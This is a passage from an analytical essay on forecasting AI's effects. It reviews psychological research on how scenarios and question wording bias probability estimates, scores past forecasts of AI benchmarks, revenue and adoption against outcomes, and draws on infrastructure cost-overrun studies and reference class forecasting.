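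No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The question may have alerted the second group to an important possibility the first group had missed, that an invasion could cause a break in relations. If so, 0.47% might even have been the better estimate. The experiment shows that at least one of the averages was wrong, but not which one. Similarly, a detailed account of AI takeover could make readers overrate the risk, or it could correct readers who had underrated it because they couldn't see how it would happen.

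Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could show that an outcome is feasible but were a poor main tool for judging its probability. Scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. In their example, the success of a careful plan is the first kind of outcome and its failure is the second, which is one reason planners can be too optimistic about projects.

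Partial deployment of AI, like the failure of a plan, can come about in several ways. Hospitals might worry about liability, power stations might open late, or staff might keep doing things the old way, and none of these is necessary. The path from automated AI research to an automated economy is easier to tell as a single story. Readers who find every step convincing may not notice that small doubts about each one add up, leaving plenty of probability for less orderly futures.

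This bias favours extreme outcomes only if they have more convincing stories. CFG's *Plateau* also links plausible steps, from a shortage of data to an investment crash, so the same bias could lead its readers to overestimate the likelihood of a moderate future.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining a single outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind.

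In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined the previous college football champions having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. If this pattern is real, reading about explosive growth might raise someone's estimate of the chance that it happens without changing their forecast of the growth rate. One small experiment is weak evidence for this, but surveys could test it by asking for both estimates.

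The experiments compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, so they don't show how far either group moved from what it would otherwise have believed. They also don't show what happens when someone imagines both outcomes. A reader of *AI 2027* pictures human extinction in one ending and abundance in the other. The two effects might cancel out, or both endings might seem more likely to the reader and futures that nobody has described less likely.

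### Spelling out the possibilities

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, which gives it a degree of support. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

support for H / (support for H + support for A).

Listing the ways an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes people judge it more likely, even though its actual probability hasn't changed. The list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. Unpacking the alternative makes people judge the event less likely.

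Suppose a reader gives "human extinction" two units of support and "anything else" eight, and so judges extinction to be 2/10, or 20%, likely. If a survey mentions extinction through war, engineered disease or loss of control over AI, support for extinction might rise to three units, and the estimate becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the survey instead lists only several ways for humanity to survive, raising the alternative's support to twelve, the estimate falls to 2/14, or 14%. If the survey does both, the estimate is 3/15, or 20% again.

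The same process can make separate estimates add up to more than 100%. When respondents estimate the probability of extinction, stagnation and abundance in separate questions, they compare each outcome with a vague "anything else" and overlook some of what that includes, so all three estimates can be too high. Requiring the answers to total 100% removes the visible inconsistency, but respondents can still give too much probability to an outcome described in a paragraph and too little to one described in two words.

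Tversky and Koehler tested whether detailed descriptions raise people's estimates only because people reasonably take the detail as a hint that the outcome is likely. They asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equalled the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. The digit gave no information about family sizes, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

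### Drifting towards equal shares

People's probability estimates depend on how many options a list contains, as well as how fully it describes them. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that estimates are biased towards equal shares for the options people see, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving each option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias appeared for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

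*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats such a judgement as a weighted mixture of a person's own assessment and an equal share. If there are n options and w is the weight on equal shares, the stated probability is

w × 1/n + (1 − w) × own assessment.

Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, a 5% chance of leading to utopia and a 90% chance of something in between. The table shows how this person would respond to different lists if w were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration.

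| Options offered | Extinction | Utopia | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own assessment, with no list | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Extinction, utopia, other | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73% |
| Extinction, utopia, four intermediate outcomes | 8.5% | 8.5% | 83% |
| Four kinds of extinction, utopia, other | 23.5% | 8.5% | 68% |

The short list nearly triples the total for the two extremes, from 10% to 27%. Splitting "other" into four intermediate outcomes lowers it to 17%, which is still too high. The list would need eighteen intermediate outcomes to remove the bias for this person, and any more would make the extremes seem too unlikely.

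Drifting towards equal shares can also lower people's estimates for the extremes. Someone who believes extinction and utopia are each 40% likely would report a combined 76% on the three-option list and 66% on the list with four intermediate outcomes, rather than 80%. Short lists can therefore make people with opposed views look more alike than they are. The same drift would have raised the 14% that economists gave to the rapid scenario, since an equal share of three options is 33%.

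Experts may rely on equal shares less than in this example. When AI Impacts offered researchers five outcomes, the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5%, while an equal share would have been 20%. Under this model, a researcher who answered 5% gave equal shares at most a quarter of the weight, and that much only if they privately thought the outcome impossible.

The wording of a single question can also suggest a partition. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's 2003 studies of such wording with 603 Americans recruited online. The median estimate for Sunday was about 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second. After reading part of a recommendation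 letter, participants gave a job candidate a median chance of 70% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 50% when it brought ten candidates to mind.

Ding and Feldman considered the replication mostly successful, but most of the effects were smaller than in the original studies. The wording made no reliable difference to answers on a question with 30 possible answers, or to whether people chose a certain $10 or a bet on which share would rise most. In the original study, 23% took the bet with the two-way wording and 11% with the other wording. In the replication, 21% and 24% did. Wording may therefore change the probabilities people state without changing what they do, which would matter if a government used survey answers to infer how much risk the public would accept.

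A question such as "Will AI cause explosive growth by 2050?" also suggests two possibilities, so it might push estimates towards 50%. A question that listed ten ranges of growth, one of them explosive, would push the estimate for explosive growth towards 10%. Both versions would inflate the estimates of forecasters who consider explosive growth very unlikely, but the first would inflate them more.

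### Best and worst cases side by side

Scenario writers often present a good and a bad future together. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on whether seeing the second future changes how people interpret the first. Participants forecast product demand and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario would happen. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite.

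The opposite scenario made people's forecasts more extreme, higher for the best case and lower for the worst, and made people more confident in them. It should have made no difference, because a forecast for a boom doesn't depend on what would happen in a slump.

Contrast separates estimates into two groups more directly than the other effects described so far. Suppose people who read only a pessimistic AI scenario forecast 1% growth, and people who read only an optimistic one forecast 7%. People who read both might instead forecast 0% for the pessimistic scenario and 8% for the optimistic one. Someone who gives the scenarios equal odds expects 4% on average either way, but reading both makes their distribution more polarised without changing how likely they think each scenario is.

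*AI 2027* and CFG both use paired endings, so they may produce this effect in readers who later make forecasts. A researcher could test for it by showing some readers only one ending.

### Whether scenarios make people less sure

Advocates of scenario planning often say it makes people less overconfident. Schoemaker (1993) tested this with business students, who forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios. Schoemaker argued that scenarios counteract one bias with another, because people find a detailed story more likely than they should and so take seriously outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

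Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Their psychology students forecast the murder rate in Chicago, world population and other social measures over five decades, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker's study had no control group and that his students were more familiar with what they were forecasting. Without a control group, his study can't rule out that some of the widening came from thinking about the same question twice.

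Wider ranges would move probability away from the centre, but they wouldn't necessarily create a second peak. An economist who expects growth between 1% and 4% might extend the range to 7% after reading about rapid AI progress. That gives the distribution a fatter tail without implying that 7% growth is more likely than 5%.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran their own studies with practising experts at workshops where American transport agencies were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each gave a recommendation on every investment before the workshop, again after working through one scenario, and once more after hearing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

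At one workshop, held at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements between the first and third rounds, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Scenarios had a large effect on individual judgements that was not visible in the average. A single scenario tended to shift judgements in the direction it supported. When experts changed their view of an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group had found it useful in the scenario, and 69% were against it if their group had found it wasteful.

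These percentages may exaggerate the scenario's influence, because the experts whose views changed had themselves voted on which investments were useful. They had also spent the morning discussing the scenario with colleagues, and the studies had no control group that held similar discussions without a scenario. The confidence figures also measure something different from Schoemaker's ranges, since a planner can be just as sure that a port needs a new rail line after learning that trade might either double or halve.

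At another workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency considered several scenarios and recommended how to fund 13 types of infrastructure. The share of their recommendations for the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% after they had considered the scenarios. Considering multiple scenarios may therefore help people prepare for different futures even if it doesn't make them less confident on average. For AI policy, this kind of preparation may be more useful than an accurate probability for each scenario.

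### From students to AI forecasters

None of these experiments included questions about AI, and many of the participants were students who spent minutes on unfamiliar problems. But expertise in a subject does not reliably prevent such errors. Tversky and Kahneman gave internists lists of symptoms and asked which a patient was most likely to have. On average, 91% judged the combination of a typical symptom and an unusual one to be more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

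Statistical training helped when the comparison was easy to see. Only 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error when they rated just the two key statements about Linda. But when the statements were mixed with six others, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made it, about the same share as untrained undergraduates. A published scenario is more like the second case, because readers see the whole story and rarely see its ending stated separately for comparison.

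Greater knowledge of a subject weakened partition dependence, but it is hard to say who has that knowledge about AI's effects in 2050. It may be split between machine learning researchers, who know about capabilities, and economists, who know how firms adopt technology. Long horizons also leave forecasters with less direct evidence, which could make them rely more on the stories and options they are given. The studies of 30- and 50-year scenarios measured confidence, so they can't show whether these other effects grow with the horizon.

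Some AI forecasters also work much more carefully than the participants did. Economists spent an average of eight hours on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for months. They had time to notice inconsistencies in their estimates and think of possibilities they had missed. But people who follow AI may read similar scenarios for years, and a brief experiment provides little evidence about the effect of such long exposure.

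The size of the effects is a stronger reason to doubt that they explain most of the disagreement. Adding an invasion of Poland slightly more than tripled the average estimate of professional forecasters in Istanbul. The odds given by the sceptics and the concerned in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* differed by a factor of about 200. An error as large as the forecasters' would account for less than a quarter of that gap on a logarithmic scale, and only if it affected just one side.

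## How earlier forecasts of AI progress and adoption turned out

Experiments can show that a question distorts people's answers, but finding out whether AI forecasters have predicted too much or too little requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of capability and deployment need separate scores, because a forecaster may underestimate one and overestimate the other, and the two errors would partly cancel in an average.

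### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

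| Probability given to the actual result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about one in 32,000, but that assumes the results were unrelated. Better language models contributed to all four, so the superforecasters' forecasts were still poor but are better counted as one mistake than as four. Given their probabilities, the chance of all four results happening together could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely one.

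Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, which is a reason not to conclude that they underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

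Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change will have a good record in most years but will miss any change as large as an industrial revolution.

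Experts' forecasts have remained somewhat too cautious even after the progress since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later wave of the institute's monthly expert panel. The median forecast for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14%, but AI had already scored 33%. Panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

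A large error can come from a single input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI. In a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but that her model had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She based her figure mainly on a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains, and she had said she was least sure of this input.

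### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
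|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
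| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the tournament's participants did. They had to look only a year ahead and could extrapolate from two years of rapid improvement. They were also enthusiasts, and the superforecasters of 2022 would have found their expectations extravagant.

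The survey respondents' largest proportional underestimate was of revenue. Part of the error arose because the survey quoted an OpenAI revenue figure that was already several months old. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple, which would have been too low even from the correct starting point, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In her next round of scoring, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she had instead underestimated capability, as her forecast of how long a task AI could complete was too low by March.

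Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert knowledge.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Accuracy in forecasting the next year's test scores was therefore little evidence of who was right about when human-level machines will arrive.

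### How AI 2027 has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares dated and numerical predictions from the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened. For each number, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. They put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June but did so in October. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.

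The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so they averaged within categories first to stop it from dominating. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so their choice made the scenario look worse. The score for the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time is harder to interpret because it depends on the baseline. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

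In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its working figure. This doesn't establish that AI progress had sped up, because the group also dropped old predictions from the grading, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where progress had been slow.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder milestone would arrive in mid-2027. This is AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo was struck that three other methods "independently" gave similar dates. These methods were based on how much AI speeds up programmers, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have favoured values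 that confirmed its existing views.

The forecasters have an interest in the result, because they wrote the scenario, chose the measures and did the grading, and their influence rests partly on the scenario's reputation. But they published the individual scores and reported large misses. The largest was public concern about AI, which has hardly risen in the survey they chose. The scenario also described China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened by then. The forecasters struggled most with measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. They lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up after a trial by the evaluation group METR found that programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 tools, so part of the low score reflects a mistaken starting point.

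A more basic limitation is that a pace score only makes sense if events are following the scenario's path. It has no natural way to show that events have taken a different course, as they seem to have done in China, rather than just moved more slowly. Many of the qualitative predictions graded as correct were also easy to make. One long passage about how developers train and instruct their models was already true when the scenario was published.

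Progress slower than the scenario's also doesn't refute what its authors believed. In a podcast interview on AXRP (episode *50*, 2026), Lifland says that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for AI to take off, but that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, and he would have been surprised if everything had happened on the scenario's dates.

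Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 2021 blog post, described what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by his co-author Alexander, calls it astonishingly accurate but lists several errors. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and American restrictions on chip exports also came sooner than he expected. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted didn't happen. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by someone outside the group, grades another forecast of AGI by 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. It finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one wrong (that openly available models would fade), and four undecided or too early to judge.

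### Users, firms and revenue

Companies' own plans for adoption have been too ambitious in some cases and too cautious in others. In December 2024, ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, and OpenAI was aiming for a billion within a year. It reported 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. The target was too high, but the shortfall is too small to matter in an argument about whether AI will transform the economy.

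Anthropic underestimated demand, even though its leaders expect very powerful AI soon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year. In the first quarter, revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about eightyfold, which no company could sustain for long.

Use by ordinary firms has risen more gradually. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. In February 2024, 5.4% said they used it, and firms' expectations implied a share of about 6.6% by early autumn. The actual share was then about 6%, so firms slightly overestimated their own adoption. By September 2025 it was nearly 10%. The reported share jumped when the bureau later widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, but this reflected the change of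 wording rather than a burst of adoption. Both versions of the question count a firm that uses AI once a fortnight the same as one that has reorganised around it.

High revenue can come with only a small effect on the economy. The $30.4 billion that surprised forecasters in 2025 was less than 0.03% of world output. Even if customers gained ten times what they paid, their gain would have been under 0.3%. A forecaster could therefore have been wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still have been right to expect no visible change in growth.

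### Driverless cars

In August 2016, Ford announced that a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals would be carrying passengers in a ride-hailing service in 2021. It closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

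Much of the delay was in capability, although people often cite these failures as proof that deployment lags behind capability. The forecasters treated driving as nearly solved when cars that handled ordinary traffic well in 2016 still could not cope with enough rare situations to drive without supervision.

Driverless taxis did arrive in some places. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and by 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities. An all-or-nothing forecast leaves out this kind of partial outcome. In 2022, Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis and a sceptic's claim that driverless cars would never work were both wrong, but the sceptic's mistake was easier to overlook because the claim had no date.

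AI office software may spread faster than self-driving cars did. A chatbot's mistake usually does less harm than a crash, and a company can offer a new model to every customer on the day it is ready, whereas Waymo has to map each city and test its cars there. AI that runs a warehouse or treats patients would face delays more like Waymo's.

### Early capability and late impact

People often summarize this record by saying that AI capabilities arrive sooner than the median forecaster expects, while effects across the economy arrive later than enthusiasts expect. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says that models become impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it later.

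The evidence on experts and superforecasters, from the tournament to the more recent panel, supports the first half of the summary well. That half does not hold for the enthusiasts, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 were close on average and whose most detailed scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. The second half has weaker evidence, mainly driverless cars, ChatGPT's missed target, the predicted wave of propaganda that did not arrive and the low level of public concern, none of which measures economic output.

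Revenue, by contrast, exceeded enthusiasts' forecasts. In an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of *AI 2027*'s authors said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. AI's usefulness, at least as customers judge it, has therefore grown faster than enthusiasts expected, although their forecasts of its capabilities were about right.

The summary also compares two different groups, so many outcomes would fit it. If the median forecaster is usually cautious and enthusiasts usually aren't, almost any moderate outcome will come sooner than the median forecaster expected and later than enthusiasts expected. A fairer test would ask the same people about both capability and economic effects. AI Digest's survey came close, but its questions about impact covered only revenue and public opinion.

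Wiblin (2026) describes direct attempts to measure the gap between AI's test scores and its practical work, including trials with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. If AI keeps doing well on well-defined tasks and badly at practical work such as running a café, benchmark forecasts could remain accurate but be of little use for predicting AI's economic effects.

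AI researchers expect a long gap between capability and full deployment. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only by 2116. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2060 and 2164. The change suggests that researchers came to see their earlier estimates as too cautious, but it is not yet evidence that the new ones are right.

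### From test scores to transformation

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy over three years and their beliefs about each of the existential risks. If short-range accuracy carried over to forecasts for 2100, the most accurate participants should have had distinctive views on those risks. But with only 38 resolved questions, many of them about subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen and weapons, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship.

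Short-term results also help distinguish between rival theories only where those theories make different short-term predictions. Suppose someone gives explosive growth by 2050 a 10% chance. If the benchmark scores and revenue of 2025 were one and a half times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, that chance should rise to about 14%. For it to reach 50%, the results would have to be nine times as likely. A mathematics olympiad medal seems unlikely to meet that threshold, because many people who expect AI to have an impact like electricity's also expect it to become very good at mathematics.

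When forecasters disagree about an unlikely event, the result is stronger evidence about whose forecast was better if the event happens than if it doesn't. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and they would need about 26 independent questions like it, all resolving the same way, for equally strong evidence.

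Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can be tested sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at about 6%. If no such system exists by then, someone who gave the prediction a 6% chance will have learned very little about whether one will exist by 2035.

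## What large infrastructure projects teach about forecasting

Few long-range forecasts about AI have known outcomes yet, but thousands of forecasts for railways, bridges and computer systems do. Planners have made them for decades, and researchers can compare each estimate with the actual result. These comparisons show how errors are distributed when professionals plan something large, and how well a correction based on past errors works. The forecasts concern cost, time and use, so they can't be used to predict what AI will do to the world.

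### Costs and passengers

In 2002, the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues published *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, which compared estimated and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives the average overrun for each type of project, adjusted for inflation. The standard deviation measures how widely projects of each type varied around their average.

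| | Projects | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 38.4 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | 62.4 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 29.9 |

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86% of the projects cost more than planned and that the average overrun was 28%. According to the paper, later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed these results. Cost estimates did not become more accurate over the roughly 70 years that the records cover.

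New railways also carried 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast, on average, and 84% of the passenger forecasts were wrong by more than a fifth. A railway with the average cost overrun and the average passenger shortfall would cost about three times as much per passenger as forecast.

Road traffic forecasts were often wrong too, half of them by more than a fifth. But actual traffic averaged only 9.5% above the forecast, because many of the errors cancelled out. The road forecasts therefore had a small bias, while rail passenger forecasts had a large one. A planner can correct a bias by moving every forecast in the same direction, but that does little to reduce errors that fall on both sides.

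### Why IT projects have fatter tails

Bridges and railways are a poor match for most AI deployment, which involves connecting new software to systems a firm already uses. IT projects are a closer match. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. There was enough information to calculate a cost overrun for 4,677 of them.

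The median project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The most extreme overrun was on a job to customise workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

About 11% of the projects cost at least twice their estimate. Above that point, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that overruns follow a power law, under which very large values are far more common than a bell curve would allow. For a project that has at least doubled its budget, the fitted curve puts the chance that it ends up costing more than x times the budget at

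(x/2)<sup>−1.3</sup>.

That is 41% for four times the budget, 12% for ten times and 5% for twenty times. The average for these projects, on the same curve, is nearly nine times the budget. If the curve is right, the other 89% of projects came in almost exactly on budget on average, so the worst tenth accounts for nearly all of the average overrun. (The real tail is fatter still beyond ten times the budget.)

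Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that these disasters happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A fault in one component forces changes in connected components, which can force further changes. Their computer simulation showed that such chain reactions can produce substantial overruns. This seems likely to apply to AI in a bank or hospital, where it must work with records, payments and security systems that already depend on one another. But these projects predate today's language models, and a firm that only gives its staff a chatbot takes little of this risk.

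The sample probably understates the problem. Only 29 of the 367 firms contacted agreed to take part, and firms that keep good records may also manage projects well. The sample also leaves out projects cancelled before completion, which are the clearest examples of "nothing" in an all-or-nothing pattern. The data could therefore show a single group of outcomes with a long tail even if many other projects had delivered nothing.

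### Optimism and strategic misrepresentation

Flyvbjerg attributes the one-sided errors to two causes. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to judge the future more favourably than experience justifies. Strategic misrepresentation occurs when planners deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project wins approval over competing projects. He expects optimism to explain more of the error when planners face little political pressure, and misrepresentation to explain more when they compete hard for money.

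Interviews with forecasters provide direct evidence of misrepresentation. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed forecasters who had repeatedly revised their figures because their superiors didn't like the results. One had raised passenger forecasts and lowered cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg heard similar accounts more than a decade later, including from a planner who told him, "You will often as a planner know the real costs."

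Interviews can't show how common this is. Flyvbjerg argues from statistics that honest estimates should fall about equally above and below the true cost, and that professionals should learn from their errors over 70 years. Transport planners' estimates were mostly too low and did not become more accurate over that period.

Honest estimates can err mostly in one direction, because a project's cost can rise much further than it can fall. A planner who reports the most likely cost will therefore tend to underestimate. This can't explain the transport record by itself, though. If costs followed a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, they would have to vary widely for 86% of projects to exceed their most likely cost. The average overrun would then be about 475%, far above the actual 28%.

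The way governments select projects can also lead to overruns, even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose two railways would each cost £100 million, and honest estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of £20 million. If a minister picks the railway with the lower estimate, that estimate will average about £89 million and will be too low three times out of four. With ten such railways to choose from, the lowest estimate will average about £69 million and is almost certain to be too low.

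The remedy for low estimates depends on their cause. An honest planner will welcome information about past overruns, but a promoter who needs a low number won't. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends independent reviews, making promoters bear the cost of their errors and, in the worst cases, criminal penalties. If the cause is selection, the minister should raise the winning estimate, especially when there were many competitors. The same caution applies to forecasts that an AI company uses to raise money, since investors are likely to hear most from the companies with the most impressive forecasts.

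### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped write a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague asked the team's expert on curriculum design how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

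The team made its first estimates from the inside view, based on the tasks ahead, its own abilities and the obstacles it could foresee. The expert's second answer took the outside view, which sets those details aside and relies on the results of similar projects. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people neglect such results and so underestimate costs, delays and risks, an error they called the planning fallacy.

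Outside information helps because people don't have to imagine each thing that might go wrong. The expert could not have named the problem that would delay the curriculum, but the earlier teams' delays already reflected problems that nobody had foreseen. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that using actual outcomes can help counter misrepresentation as well as optimism, because a promoter can manipulate an estimate more easily than the recorded costs of finished projects.

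### Reference class forecasting, step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one. It has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the distribution of their outcomes, such as the share of projects that overran by less than 10%, 20% or 50%.
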